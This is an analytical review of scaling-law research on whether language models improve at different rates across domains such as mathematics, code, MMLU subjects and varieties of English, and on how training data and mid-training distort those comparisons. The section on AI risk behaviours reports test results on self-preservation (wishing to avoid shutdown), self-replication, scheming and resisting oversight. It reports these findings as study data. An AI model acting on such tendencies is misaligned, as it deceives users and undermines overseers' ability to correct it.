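*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2026) proposes predicting accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a formula with two constants fits models of up to 17 billion parameters. This keeps errors in the loss prediction from affecting the accuracy prediction, but it requires models trained with the same ratio, which public base models rarely share.

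Even the first step needs care, because loss can look irregular in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of this to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. They fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. No scaling law was visible when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but one appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, since a greater share of combinations gave results close to the best.

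Badly tuned small models would probably make a compute curve too steep, because they would score further below their potential than large models would. Comparing domains using the same models should cancel part of this error. The paper also acknowledges that better metrics reduce the irregularity of benchmark scores but don't eliminate it.

### Averages and individual questions

Averaging over tasks produces much smoother curves. Gadre and colleagues found individual tasks hard to predict but forecast a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. They selected the 17 from an original 46 by keeping tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues' count and this forecast come from the same experiments, so the disagreement is partly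 about whether to judge tasks one at a time.

This suggests comparing domains with many benchmarks in each. An average of a dozen mathematics tests should give a steadier slope than GSM8K alone. But an average can be smooth while its parts move in opposite directions, and it can't correct an error that all the tests share. If every coding benchmark requires a complete working program, the average still gives no credit for partly correct programs.

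Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, go the other way and model each question separately. They borrow item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(d_j(θ_i − z_j))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability boundary, θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Truong and colleagues fitted this to 6,612 saved copies of models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Ability rose roughly linearly with log compute. Once they had calibrated the questions, they needed only 50 from each benchmark to estimate how a new model scales.

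Separating ability from difficulty corrects a distortion that converting scores to log-odds does not. In an invented example, every question in domain A has a difficulty of 0, while half the questions in domain B have a difficulty of −2 and half 2. All questions have d = 1, and ability in each domain rises from −1 to 1. Domain A's score rises from 27% to 73%, a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, while domain B's rises from 39% to 61%, a gain of only 0.9. Models learned both domains equally fast, but B's curve is flatter because its questions vary more in difficulty.

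The method still doesn't provide a common unit of ability for mathematics and history, because doubling every ability and difficulty in a domain and halving every d leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data determine only the product of d and the rate at which ability grows, which is the log-odds gained on a particular question per step of compute. Analysts could compare this product for typical questions in two domains, but they would have to decide which questions are typical.

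### Letters or full answers

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement about irregularity to evaluation choices, especially the prompt. It tests three formats on MMLU. The usual format lists the options and asks for a letter. The continuation format leaves out the options and resembles the cloze questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. The mixed format lists the options but scores the letter and the full text of each answer together.

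| Format | Variance explained by compute | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 28% | 82.0% |
| Continuation | 68% | 57.7% |
| Mixed | 61% | 81.3% |

The letter format gives high accuracy but poor predictability, perhaps partly because small models have not learned to answer with letters. Bhagia and colleagues note that this ability appears only in models with several billion parameters. With continuations, a model may split its probability among several wordings of the same answer, such as "car" and "automobile", leaving too little for the wording on the test.

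The mixed format keeps most of the advantages of both. Held and colleagues relate loss to accuracy with a second curve, which also applied to public models left out of the fit. This is good evidence that much of MMLU's irregularity comes from how people administer it. It is less helpful for tasks that require a long written answer, since these have no list of options to include in the prompt.

### The effect on a ranking of domains

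Changing only the format moves the best MMLU score by 24 points, more than many of the gaps that lead people to call one domain harder than another. The usual tests also differ in format across domains. Knowledge benchmarks often require a letter, GSM8K an exact number, and HumanEval a program that passes every test. Some of the apparent difficulty of coding therefore comes from requiring the whole program to work, and some of the apparent ease of factual knowledge comes from providing a list of options.

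The sceptics are right that a curve for one benchmark, under one scoring rule, cannot establish how hard a domain is. But their evidence doesn't show that all domains respond to compute in the same way, or that the differences can't be measured. A difference in slope is more credible if it appears across several benchmarks and holds when the format and metric change. It is easiest to look for differences within a single benchmark, where every subject has the same type of question. Held and colleagues compare the subject areas of MMLU in this way.

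## Whether domains improve at different rates with the same compute

The four views first disagree about whether the same increase in compute improves every domain equally. Ruan and colleagues' equations allow the rates to differ, researchers who stress practice on the test task would suspect that training data explains much of any difference, and the sceptics doubt that anyone can measure a difference. Held and colleagues' experiments, which control for more factors than most, suggest that domains do improve at different rates, at least in small models, and that a domain that looks harder at first can improve faster.

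### Why raw slopes mislead

Accuracy is hard to compare between domains because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions but not on programming problems. Held and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. This is the number of bits needed to encode each byte (roughly one letter) of the answer using the model's predictions. The loss can fall while accuracy is still at chance.

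Losses in different domains are not directly comparable, because some text is harder for any model to predict. Code repeats keywords and brackets, while a name or a date may be impossible to guess from its context. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found lower losses on code benchmarks than on factual questions, although about 58% of their training text was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. They suggest that code may be inherently more predictable. A domain with a high starting loss also has more room to improve, so measuring improvement by the drop in loss tends to favor it.

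### The ratio of two power laws

Held and colleagues compare losses by dividing them. They start from the assumption that loss falls as a power of compute, a pattern that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made famous with trends covering more than seven orders of magnitude. With F for compute, the loss in one domain is

E(F) = αF^(−β)

where α sets the level of the loss and β the rate at which it falls. One domain serves as the baseline (b), and the other, the one of interest, is the treatment (t). Dividing the second loss by the first gives

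G(F) = E_t(F)/E_b(F) = (α_t/α_b) · F^(β_b − β_t) = γF^Δβ

so γ = α_t/α_b and Δβ = β_b − β_t. If Δβ is negative, the treatment domain improves faster and the ratio falls. If it is positive, the ratio rises, and if it is zero, the ratio stays the same at every budget. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log G = log γ + Δβ log F, which an ordinary regression can fit. Held and colleagues interpret Δβ only when its sign is statistically significant at the 5% level.

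They describe γ as the initial disparity. Taken literally, it is the ratio at a compute budget of one operation. No model exists at that budget, so the ratio at a realistic budget is easier to interpret.

The division cancels any constant factor in a domain's loss, such as one that comes from measuring in bits rather than another unit, but it doesn't cancel an added constant.

### MMLU's subject areas

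Held and colleagues trained 255 models with the same architecture and recipe, 85 on each of three corpora. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with synthetic rewordings of it. At each compute budget, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text to keep total compute the same. They used the best balance of size and text to draw the curve. Public models differ in this balance, which complicates comparisons between them.

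In the models trained on Nemotron-CC, loss on MMLU's science and mathematics (STEM) questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose 100-fold. Loss on humanities questions, which include law and philosophy, fell from 3.16 to a fitted value of 1.61. The exponents follow from these figures:

β_STEM = log10(2.45/1.56)/2 ≈ 0.098

β_humanities = log10(3.16/1.61)/2 ≈ 0.146

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the STEM loss by about 20% and the humanities loss by about 29%. With STEM as the baseline, Δβ is about −0.048, and the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03. Testing only the smallest models would have made the humanities look much harder, even though their loss fell faster with compute.

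Other subjects also caught up with STEM. The table gives each area's disadvantage at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → none | 8% → none |

(The percentages for Nemotron-CC are close to what the losses give if the difference is a share of the humanities loss, which would be 22% and 3%.)

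The direction is the same in all three corpora, but the speed differs. The agreement in direction makes the result more credible than a single curve would. On the same reading of the percentages, Δβ for the humanities is about −0.02 with DCLM Baseline and about −0.06 with CommonPile. Held and colleagues attribute the starting gaps in the two web corpora to a shortage of sound legal and philosophical writing on the web. CommonPile has more of that writing, yet its smallest models had the largest humanities gap, so the explanation fits the end of the curves better than the beginning.

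### What the ratio leaves in

The relative law leaves out the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute can remove, and this part alone can make the exponents differ. In an invented example, the removable loss in each of two domains halves from 1.0 to 0.5 between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs. The irreducible loss is 1.0 in the first domain and 0.2 in the second, so total loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 in the first and from 1.2 to 0.7 in the second. The fitted exponents are then 0.06 and 0.12, so the second domain seems to improve twice as fast, although the removable loss falls at the same rate in both.

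The same explanation could fit the Nemotron-CC figures. If the loss floor were 1.00 for STEM answers and 0.63 for humanities answers, the removable loss would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.6 in both. A floor could show up as a bend in the curve at intermediate budgets, but a slight bend is hard to see over a 100-fold range.

Fitting a floor for each task is practical. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits the loss on each of 17 tasks with the form E + A·C^(−α), where E is the floor, and converts each predicted loss into accuracy. For a larger model left out of the fit, the predicted composite score was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387.

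Without a floor, the relative law also makes odd predictions at larger compute. On the Nemotron-CC line, the humanities and STEM losses are equal at about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, and by 10^23 the humanities loss is 26% below the STEM loss. With floors, the ratio of the two losses would level off at the ratio of their floors.

### Varieties of English

Gaps between domains can also widen as compute grows. Held and colleagues measured loss on the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each of several countries, collected to a common plan. They used only the written texts and took US English as the baseline. Loss fell for every variety, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5% relative to US English, Singaporean English barely moved, Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8% and Sri Lankan English fell behind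 by 0.5 to 0.9%.

As a result, the ranking of some varieties changed. With CommonPile, Singaporean English began slightly behind Nigerian English and overtook it at 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. Held and colleagues report a three-point gap between the two at 10^20 FLOPs, but this doesn't quite match the reported slopes, which are so small that the lines would have separated by only about 0.2 points after crossing.

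Across ten varieties of English, the slopes correlated with the number of English speakers who were online in each country when researchers collected the texts, at between 0.82 and 0.84 on all three corpora. The starting gaps showed no clear relationship with the number of speakers. If that number is a fair proxy for how much of each variety the training data contain, then more text in a domain makes it improve faster with compute without necessarily improving its starting performance. The sample is only ten countries, and those with many speakers online may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to treat a slope as a property of the domain alone.

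The effect of scaling also depended on whether the model or the amount of training text grew. When Held and colleagues enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties shifted much as they had before. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, all varieties improved and the gaps stayed almost constant. That model is tiny, so this result may not hold for larger ones.

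There is also a theoretical reason to expect exponents to differ. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the rate at which loss falls with more training data from two measurable properties of the text. One is how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more of the preceding text. This property was the same across different model architectures, so it seems to depend on the text rather than the model. If legal and scientific writing differ in this property, loss on them should fall at different rates when data are the limiting factor. The rest of the training mixture also affects the rate of improvement. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), removing code or mathematics from the data slowed improvement on HumanEval.

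### AI risk behaviours

The third case uses test questions that Anthropic generated with language models to look for worrying tendencies, such as a wish to avoid being shut down. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that their models gave to the worrying answers. This probability rose with compute for answers about self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming (such as deceiving users) and incorrigibility (such as resisting oversight), it stayed flat or fell. The steepest decline was for incorrigibility in models trained on Nemotron-CC, at 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

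These results show that more pretraining compute doesn't change every measured quantity in the same direction. They don't measure difficulty, because a base model that completes a sentence about wanting more computing power has shown neither an ability nor an intention. They also show how relative measures can mislead. With CommonPile, the probability of scheming answers did not change, but it fell relative to the probability of self-improvement answers, which rose.

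### General knowledge levels off in one long run

Results from a much larger model seem at first to contradict the convergence on MMLU. In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and tested it on 19 benchmarks every 5,000 training steps. General knowledge scores leveled off within the first trillion tokens, while scores on code and science (including mathematics) kept rising through 4 trillion, although more slowly towards the end.

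Only the scores from those first 4 trillion tokens are useful as a compute curve, because Qin and colleagues then increased the shares of code and science in the data and began to lower the learning rate. Code and science scores began to rise faster again, but either change could have caused that, and the change in data targeted those domains.

The plateau is partly an effect of how compute is plotted. Scaling curves use the logarithm of compute, and going from 1 trillion to 4 trillion tokens covers only 0.6 orders of magnitude. A benchmark that gained 5 points per tenfold increase in compute would gain 3 points over that range and look almost flat on a linear axis. This doesn't explain why code and science scores kept rising over the same range. Those scores may have been on the steep part of their S-curves, and comparing them in log-odds would help show whether they were.

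The two studies also divide knowledge differently. Held and colleagues compare subjects within one multiple-choice test. Qin and colleagues compare the general group (MMLU as a whole, trivia and everyday common sense) with the science group (school arithmetic, competition mathematics and MMLU's STEM questions). Humanities scores could catch up with STEM scores on questions that mostly test recall, while multi-step reasoning improves faster than both.

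A more important difference is that the 3-billion-parameter model's size was fixed. Roberts and colleagues trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and found the best size for each skill. At equal compute, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code. This difference remained when they compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant training data, though they checked this only at the smallest budget. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and therefore take up more of the model's capacity.

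If so, a model of fixed size reaches its capacity for storing facts while it can still improve at code. The plateau would then reflect the capacity of a 3-billion-parameter model, and general knowledge could keep improving with compute if model size also grew. Higher benchmark scores were still possible. The finished model scored 50% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 68%. But the newer OLMo-3, also with 7 billion parameters, scored only 55%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

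This account reconciles the two findings reasonably well, since it allows domains to converge when models and data grow together and to separate when only the data grow. It also makes a fair test harder to design. The balance of model size and training text that is best for text in general will tend to give models that are too small for facts and too large for code, so no single balance is neutral between domains. The problem seems to shrink with scale. The best model size for a given compute budget varied by over 30% between validation texts at the smallest budget that Roberts and colleagues studied, and by a little over 10% at the largest three.

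### Small models and distant forecasts

Held and colleagues used compute budgets too small to improve accuracy much. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in a newer open collection called Delphi, reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs even as the probabilities improve smoothly. All the convergence on MMLU therefore happened before the models could answer many of the questions. Lower loss on the correct answer may not raise accuracy at the same rate in every subject, because probability may also shift towards tempting wrong options.

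Small errors in predicted loss can also cause large errors in predicted accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried the usual two-step forecast on GSM8K. The curve from loss to accuracy fitted well, but the predicted losses became inaccurate when the forecast had to extrapolate across enough larger models. The target model, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, lay near the steepest part of the accuracy curve, where a slight error in loss changes the predicted accuracy most.

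Forecasts of loss are also ambiguous. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four sets of scaling experiments and searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training budget, those curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference came from imperfect fitting, but on synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. The relative law does not show this ambiguity because it has only two constants and assumes there is no floor.

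Predicting the performance of frontier models requires extrapolating much further than 300-fold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOPs by 2026. That threshold is a million times the largest compute budget in the relative scaling experiments, so a ranking of domains by their slopes at 10^20 FLOPs is weak evidence about models trained with that much compute.

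### An experiment that could settle it

The Delphi collection would allow a much stronger test. Its models range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs and follow one recipe, with repeated runs at some of the larger budgets. Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's overall loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than that model took to train, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.2%. Researchers could register a similar forecast for the ratio between domains.

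Researchers would fit the ratio to models below 10^21 FLOPs, once with floors and once without, and publish both forecasts for 10^23 FLOPs. The forecasts could differ widely. If the Nemotron-CC trend carried over, the fit without floors would put humanities loss about a quarter below STEM loss, while with floors the ratio could level off well before that. Accuracy is above chance at that scale, so researchers could use the same models to check whether accuracy, measured in log-odds, also rises more in the domain whose loss falls faster. Each domain would need several benchmarks, all in the same format.

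A second set of models, all the same size but trained on increasing amounts of text, would test the explanation for the daVinci-LLM plateau. If general knowledge leveled off in this set but kept improving in the set where model size increases, limited capacity would be the likely cause.

If all the models are trained on one corpus, a difference between domains could come from the training data instead of the domains themselves. Delphi's training mixture adds code and mathematical text to Nemotron-CC, which may steepen the curves for the domains being compared. The experiment would also need models trained on at least one other corpus with a different mixture, and the difference between domains would have to appear on both corpora.

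## Whether any training data count as generic

The estimate C ≈ 6ND counts the arithmetic operations used in training, whatever the text. Training on a token of Python takes as much compute as training on a token of a novel, but the Python raises a coding score far more. Two base models with equal compute can therefore have seen very different amounts of text relevant to a domain, even if neither has had any post-training. If no mixture of text is neutral between domains, a compute-only curve always describes compute used to train on a particular corpus.

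### More code makes the coding curve steeper

Kimia Hamidieh, Lester Mackey and David Alvarez-Melis measured the effect of the training mixture in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*. Some of their evidence comes from DataDecide, a set of small models trained on several versions of the same corpus, some with whole sources removed. On HumanEval, the part of the loss that depends on data fell with an exponent of 0.45 when the corpus was complete and 0.18 when it contained no code, so ten times as many tokens would cut it by 65% in the first case and 34% in the second. Most analysts would accept both sets of models as untargeted, yet estimates of how strongly coding responds to scale differ greatly between them.

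The researchers then fitted a general formula to 52 open base models with between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. They sorted each model's training text into eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and general web text. For each benchmark, the loss is

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) · ∏ₖ (uₖD)^(−γₖuₖ)

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and uₖ is the share of tokens from domain k. The coefficient γₖ shows whether text from that domain lowers the loss faster or slower than the benchmark's usual rate. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. Collecting the powers of D gives a total exponent of

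β + Σₖ uₖγₖ

so the mixture changes the slope of the curve as well as its height. If every γ is zero, only the total number of tokens matters.

The table gives the fitted coefficients for three benchmarks.

| Training text | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Web | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
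| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

Replacing 10 percentage points of web text with code would add 0.1 × (0.47 + 0.45), or about 0.09, to the exponent for HumanEval and about 0.04 to the one for GSM8K. (The researchers converted each benchmark's results to ranks on a common scale before fitting, so these numbers are not comparable with the 0.45 and 0.18 above.)

A negative coefficient means that text from one domain slows improvement in another. Books and encyclopedias had this effect most clearly on the two coding benchmarks. Part of the harm arises because the shares must add up to 100%, so a page from a novel displaces something more useful. Code helped more when the corpus also contained mathematics or science, while mathematics and books together did less well than their separate effects would predict. Some of the harm may shrink with scale. Scientific text had a coefficient of −0.54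 for ARC Challenge, which is itself a science test, but only −0.18 among models with at least a billion parameters.

Model size and total tokens alone predicted the coding loss of models left out of the fit with an R² of 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.20 on MBPP. Adding the composition of the training data raised these to 0.92 and 0.88.

These gains are probably larger than they would be for a typical collection of public models, because DataDecide, which supplies 30 of the 52 models, deliberately varied the training mixture. Nearly all commercial base models are trained on some code, so there would be less variation for composition to explain. The figures describe loss on correct programs rather than problems solved, because 55% of the models failed every HumanEval problem. Models with lower loss tended to solve more problems, but the rank correlation was only moderate (an absolute value of 0.54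 on HumanEval and 0.39 on MBPP).

The individual coefficients are less certain than the overall fit. Two directions of variation account for 95% of the differences between the mixtures, and one of them is mostly the share of code. Mathematics has the largest coefficient for HumanEval but makes up at most a few percent of any model's text.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the formula by training new models with 30 million and 150 million parameters on the mixtures it predicted would be best and worst for each of three benchmarks. For HumanEval, the predicted best was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. At 150 million parameters, the loss was 0.72 bits per byte with the predicted best mixture, 0.87 with an even mixture and 1.06 with the predicted worst. The predicted best beat the predicted worst on all three benchmarks at both sizes. But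 the even mixture beat the predicted best for IFEval at the smaller size and lost to the predicted worst for GSM8K at the larger one, so the formula is a good guide to what helps code but only a rough guide for the other two benchmarks.

### How much composition matters among public models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied a more ordinary sample of 92 base models, mostly released between 2019 and 2024. For each model they recorded the size, the number of training tokens, architectural details, the share of the training data in English, and the shares made up of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. They then trained decision-tree models to predict scores on a range of benchmarks, first from size and tokens alone and then from all the features. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

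| Benchmark | Size and tokens only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (five worked examples) | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark by between 3% and 28%, a much smaller improvement than Hamidieh and colleagues found for code. The method may understate the effect of data composition, because a decision tree can use model size and token count to recognize a model family. For instance, every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a tree that splits on token count can learn how models trained on Pythia's corpus perform without any features describing that corpus.

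The share of code in the training data mattered most among the features unrelated to scale. Models trained on more than 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks such as HellaSwag and Winogrande. A share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Models whose output looked more like web pages did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects.

These findings are correlations, so Liu, Bertsch and colleagues tested them by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results largely agreed with the correlations. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and more web text generally hurt TruthfulQA, although a model with 50% web text had a slightly better loss than one with 30%. Each model was trained on only 10 billion tokens.

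### Why equal compute is not equal treatment

Even with a fixed corpus, the same number of FLOPs can favor one domain, depending on how it is split between model size and training text. For example, 6 × 10^21 FLOPs can train a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens or a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 billion. Roberts and colleagues found that factual questions benefit more from larger models and code from more text. They noticed the pattern on one group of datasets and confirmed it on another. Their main experiments ran from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.

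Their usual corpus had nearly three times as much factual text as code, which could have caused the difference. To check, they varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80% and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, training 16 models on each mixture at the smallest budget. More relevant text raised the best model size for both skills, so the mixture explains part of the difference. But a difference remained at equal shares, and the best size for factual questions rose faster as the share grew. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the corpus had about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

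Changing the data mixture could also affect loss more than changing compute. When Roberts and colleagues increased the share of code, loss on code fell more than when they kept the usual corpus and moved to the next compute budget. If a coding curve pools models trained on different shares of code, much of its slope could therefore come from differences in their corpora.

The comparison at equal shares is only rough because factual text, unlike code, is hard to identify. Facts are scattered through all kinds of documents.

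### Mid-training puts targeting inside the base model

Developers increasingly finish pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses selected text, usually rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and they release the result as a base model. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for any intermediate phase before post-training. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, note that other researchers have also applied it to training on longer documents.

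The Allen Institute for AI's report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows how much this phase can change domain scores. In one experiment, the developers tried three mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, another consisted mainly of them, and the third was close to the released model's mixture.

| Average score | No mathematics or code | Mainly mathematics and code | Final mixture |
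|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Science multiple choice | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Other multiple choice | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Written answers to questions | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

The three models would sit at the same point on the compute axis, yet the highest mathematics score is more than twice the lowest. The tokens that caused this difference amount to less than 2% of the roughly 6 trillion the developers planned for pretraining. The knowledge scores varied much less, so mid-training is more likely to distort a mathematics or coding baseline than a factual one.

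Runwal and colleagues found similar effects in other model families. They gave seven base models the same mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, which raised mathematics scores by 15 to 40 points and coding scores by 5 to 12. For Llama 3.1 8B, this added about 0.2% to its training compute and raised its average on three mathematics tests from 2% to 36%. Some of the improvement came from learning to write out longer reasoning rather than from new mathematical knowledge.

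Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter Granite-4 Micro scored 50% on MATH500 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small scored 27%. Afterwards they scored 79% and 81%. The smaller model's early lead seems to reflect its previous training data more than any lasting advantage in mathematics.

Mid-training can also flatten a curve, which is the opposite of the effect of a larger share of code. In an experiment described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta added the training questions from GSM8K and MATH to the last phase of pretraining. Scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Training every model in a family this way would raise the scores of the smallest models and make mathematics look less responsive to compute. Meta left such training sets out of the data for its released models. *Closing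 the Loop* (2026) reports including them, after removing documents that overlapped with the test questions.

Developers also choose the mixture in response to scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that the mid-training of its 8-billion-parameter model focused on mathematics and code because the model lagged furthest behind there. The developers compared four mixtures and kept the only one that improved every benchmark. If weak domains tend to get extra text, a regression of scores on composition will underestimate how much that text helps.

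Using a checkpoint from before mid-training would remove the most concentrated targeting, but the first phase of training isn't neutral either. For *Olmo 3*, the developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, predicted how each mixture would affect loss on a set of benchmark tasks, and chose the one with the lowest predicted average loss. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of web pages on science, mathematics and software. When they used tasks that emphasized coding instead, the procedure produced a mixture better suited to coding.

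These differences persist even when models receive the same fine-tuning before testing. Liu, Neubig and Xiong trained one 1-billion-parameter model on web text alone and another on web text with 20% code mixed in after the first tenth of training, then fine-tuned both on the same Python dataset. The model trained on code earlier finished with a loss of 1.89, compared with 2.17 for the other. Adding mathematics to the earlier training lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.94 to 0.85 after identical fine-tuning. Mixing in data from unrelated domains made little difference.

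### Naming the corpus or adjusting for it

One response is to give up on a generic baseline and name the corpus, reporting, for example, how fast mathematics improves with compute on Nemotron-CC. This claim is precise, and other researchers can check it if the corpus is public. Repeating the measurement on other corpora shows how far it generalizes. When Held and colleagues compared three corpora, the difference between subjects had the same direction in each but varied in size.

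Such a baseline can still serve as a reference for models with secret training data. If a proprietary base model's compute were known, an analyst could measure how far the model lies above the curve. But that distance would combine the effects of better text, better architecture and mid-training, which the score alone could not separate. The choice of corpus is also partly arbitrary. Lightly filtered web text would be a reasonable convention because nobody selected it to raise a particular score, but it still covers some subjects much more than others.

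The other response is to adjust for composition statistically. Suppose a domain's log-odds follow

a + bx + cu

where x is the logarithm of compute and u is the share of relevant text. If u rises by r with each tenfold increase in compute, a curve that ignores u has a slope of b + cr. With b = 0.8, c = 4 and r = 0.05, the slope would be 1.0, and a fifth of it would come from the changing mixture. Published shares allow a regression to separate b from c, provided that models with similar compute have different mixtures. Without the shares, the data identify only the sum, and every division of it fits equally well.

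Liu, Bertsch and colleagues found a partial substitute for missing records of training data. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages with no prompt and used another language model to sort the passages by type. Among models whose training data is known, the estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share. The method needs a base model that outsiders can run, which rules out most proprietary ones.

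Even accurate shares leave out when a model saw the text. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models first on D₁ tokens of web text and then on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics. The final loss followed

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where the constants are positive. The longer the first phase, the smaller the exponent on the second, so each further doubling of specialist text helps less. A million tokens of code late in a long run are not equivalent to a million early in a short one, but a regression on overall shares counts them equally. It would also record the mid-training of Olmo 3 as a change of less than two percentage points in the mixture.

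A domain's share of the training data also doesn't measure the quality of that data. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on different mathematics corpora with the same number of tokens. The model trained on the paper's new corpus scored 40.6 on MATH, 4.8 points above a model trained on one of the alternatives. The new corpus also raised coding scores, apparently because its web pages kept their code snippets intact. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a set of synthetic arithmetic problems whose solutions were first written as code. Training on this set lowered arithmetic scores, while training on it with rewritten solutions raised them dramatically, even though both versions would count as mathematics in a table of shares.

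Naming the corpus is the better way to measure difficulty because it replaces an assumption about missing data with a condition that others can reproduce. Adjustment is more useful for judging whether a model family's unusual coding or mathematics scores could come from its training text.

A stronger test would vary compute and composition independently. Researchers would train models at several compute budgets on mixtures with different shares of mathematics, code and factual text, with no mid-training, and choose the best model size for each skill separately. If two domains had the same slope whenever their shares matched, the training text would explain why their slopes differ on other mixtures. If one domain's slope remained steeper at every matched share, and on text from different sources, the difference would more plausibly come from the domain itself.

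Roberts and colleagues estimate that repeating their mixture experiments at larger budgets would have required training well over 1,000 models. A cheaper step would be for developers to release the last checkpoint before mid-training, along with token counts for each domain and phase. Outsiders could then test the base model before and after mid-training to measure how much of each domain's score came from that phase.

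## How much targeted post-training adds in each domain

A base model released from before mid-training would give analysts a cleaner starting point, but they would still need a common unit to compare what later training adds in each domain. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may not represent the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on a knowledge test. Analysts can use pretraining compute as the unit by estimating how much more of it a general training run would need to produce the same gain.

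### Converting a gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a way to compare improvements on different benchmarks. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
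3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If scores rise by b points for each tenfold increase in compute and the improvement adds Δ points, then

C′/C = 10^(Δ/b)

A post-training gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(gain/slope), where the slope is how much each tenfold increase in compute adds to the score. If the slope is 5 points, a 10-point gain is equivalent to 100 times the compute. The formula also works in log-odds, as long as both the gain and the slope are measured that way.

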